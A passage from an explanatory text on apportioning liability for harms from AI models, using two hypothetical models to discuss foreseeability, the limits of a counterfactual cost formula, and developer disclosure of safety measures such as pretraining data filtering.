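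When people assign blame, they usually consider what each party could have foreseen as well as who supplied the dangerous skill. Model A's developer supplied its skill, while model B's came mainly from whoever published the dataset. But if that dataset was well known before B's release, B's developer could have spent $100 on fine-tuning to find out what would happen. A's developer may have run every reasonable test and still missed the skill. In that case, B's developer would seem more careless, even though it contributed less of the skill.

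The cost formula can't divide the blame either. Suppose B is the only model that can learn from the dataset, and that causing the harm any other way would cost $1 million. Removing either the model or the dataset brings the cost back up to $1 million, so each accounts for the whole saving, and adding their contributions counts it twice. To divide responsibility, a court or legislature has to look at something else, such as what each party knew and how easily it could have prevented the harm.

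Kapoor and colleagues recommend that developers state which safety measures they have taken and which they leave to others. The developer of a model like B, for example, could state which subjects it filtered out of the pretraining data and what fine-tuning it tried before release. Somebody who then trained the model on one of those subjects could not easily claim that the developer had supplied the knowledge.
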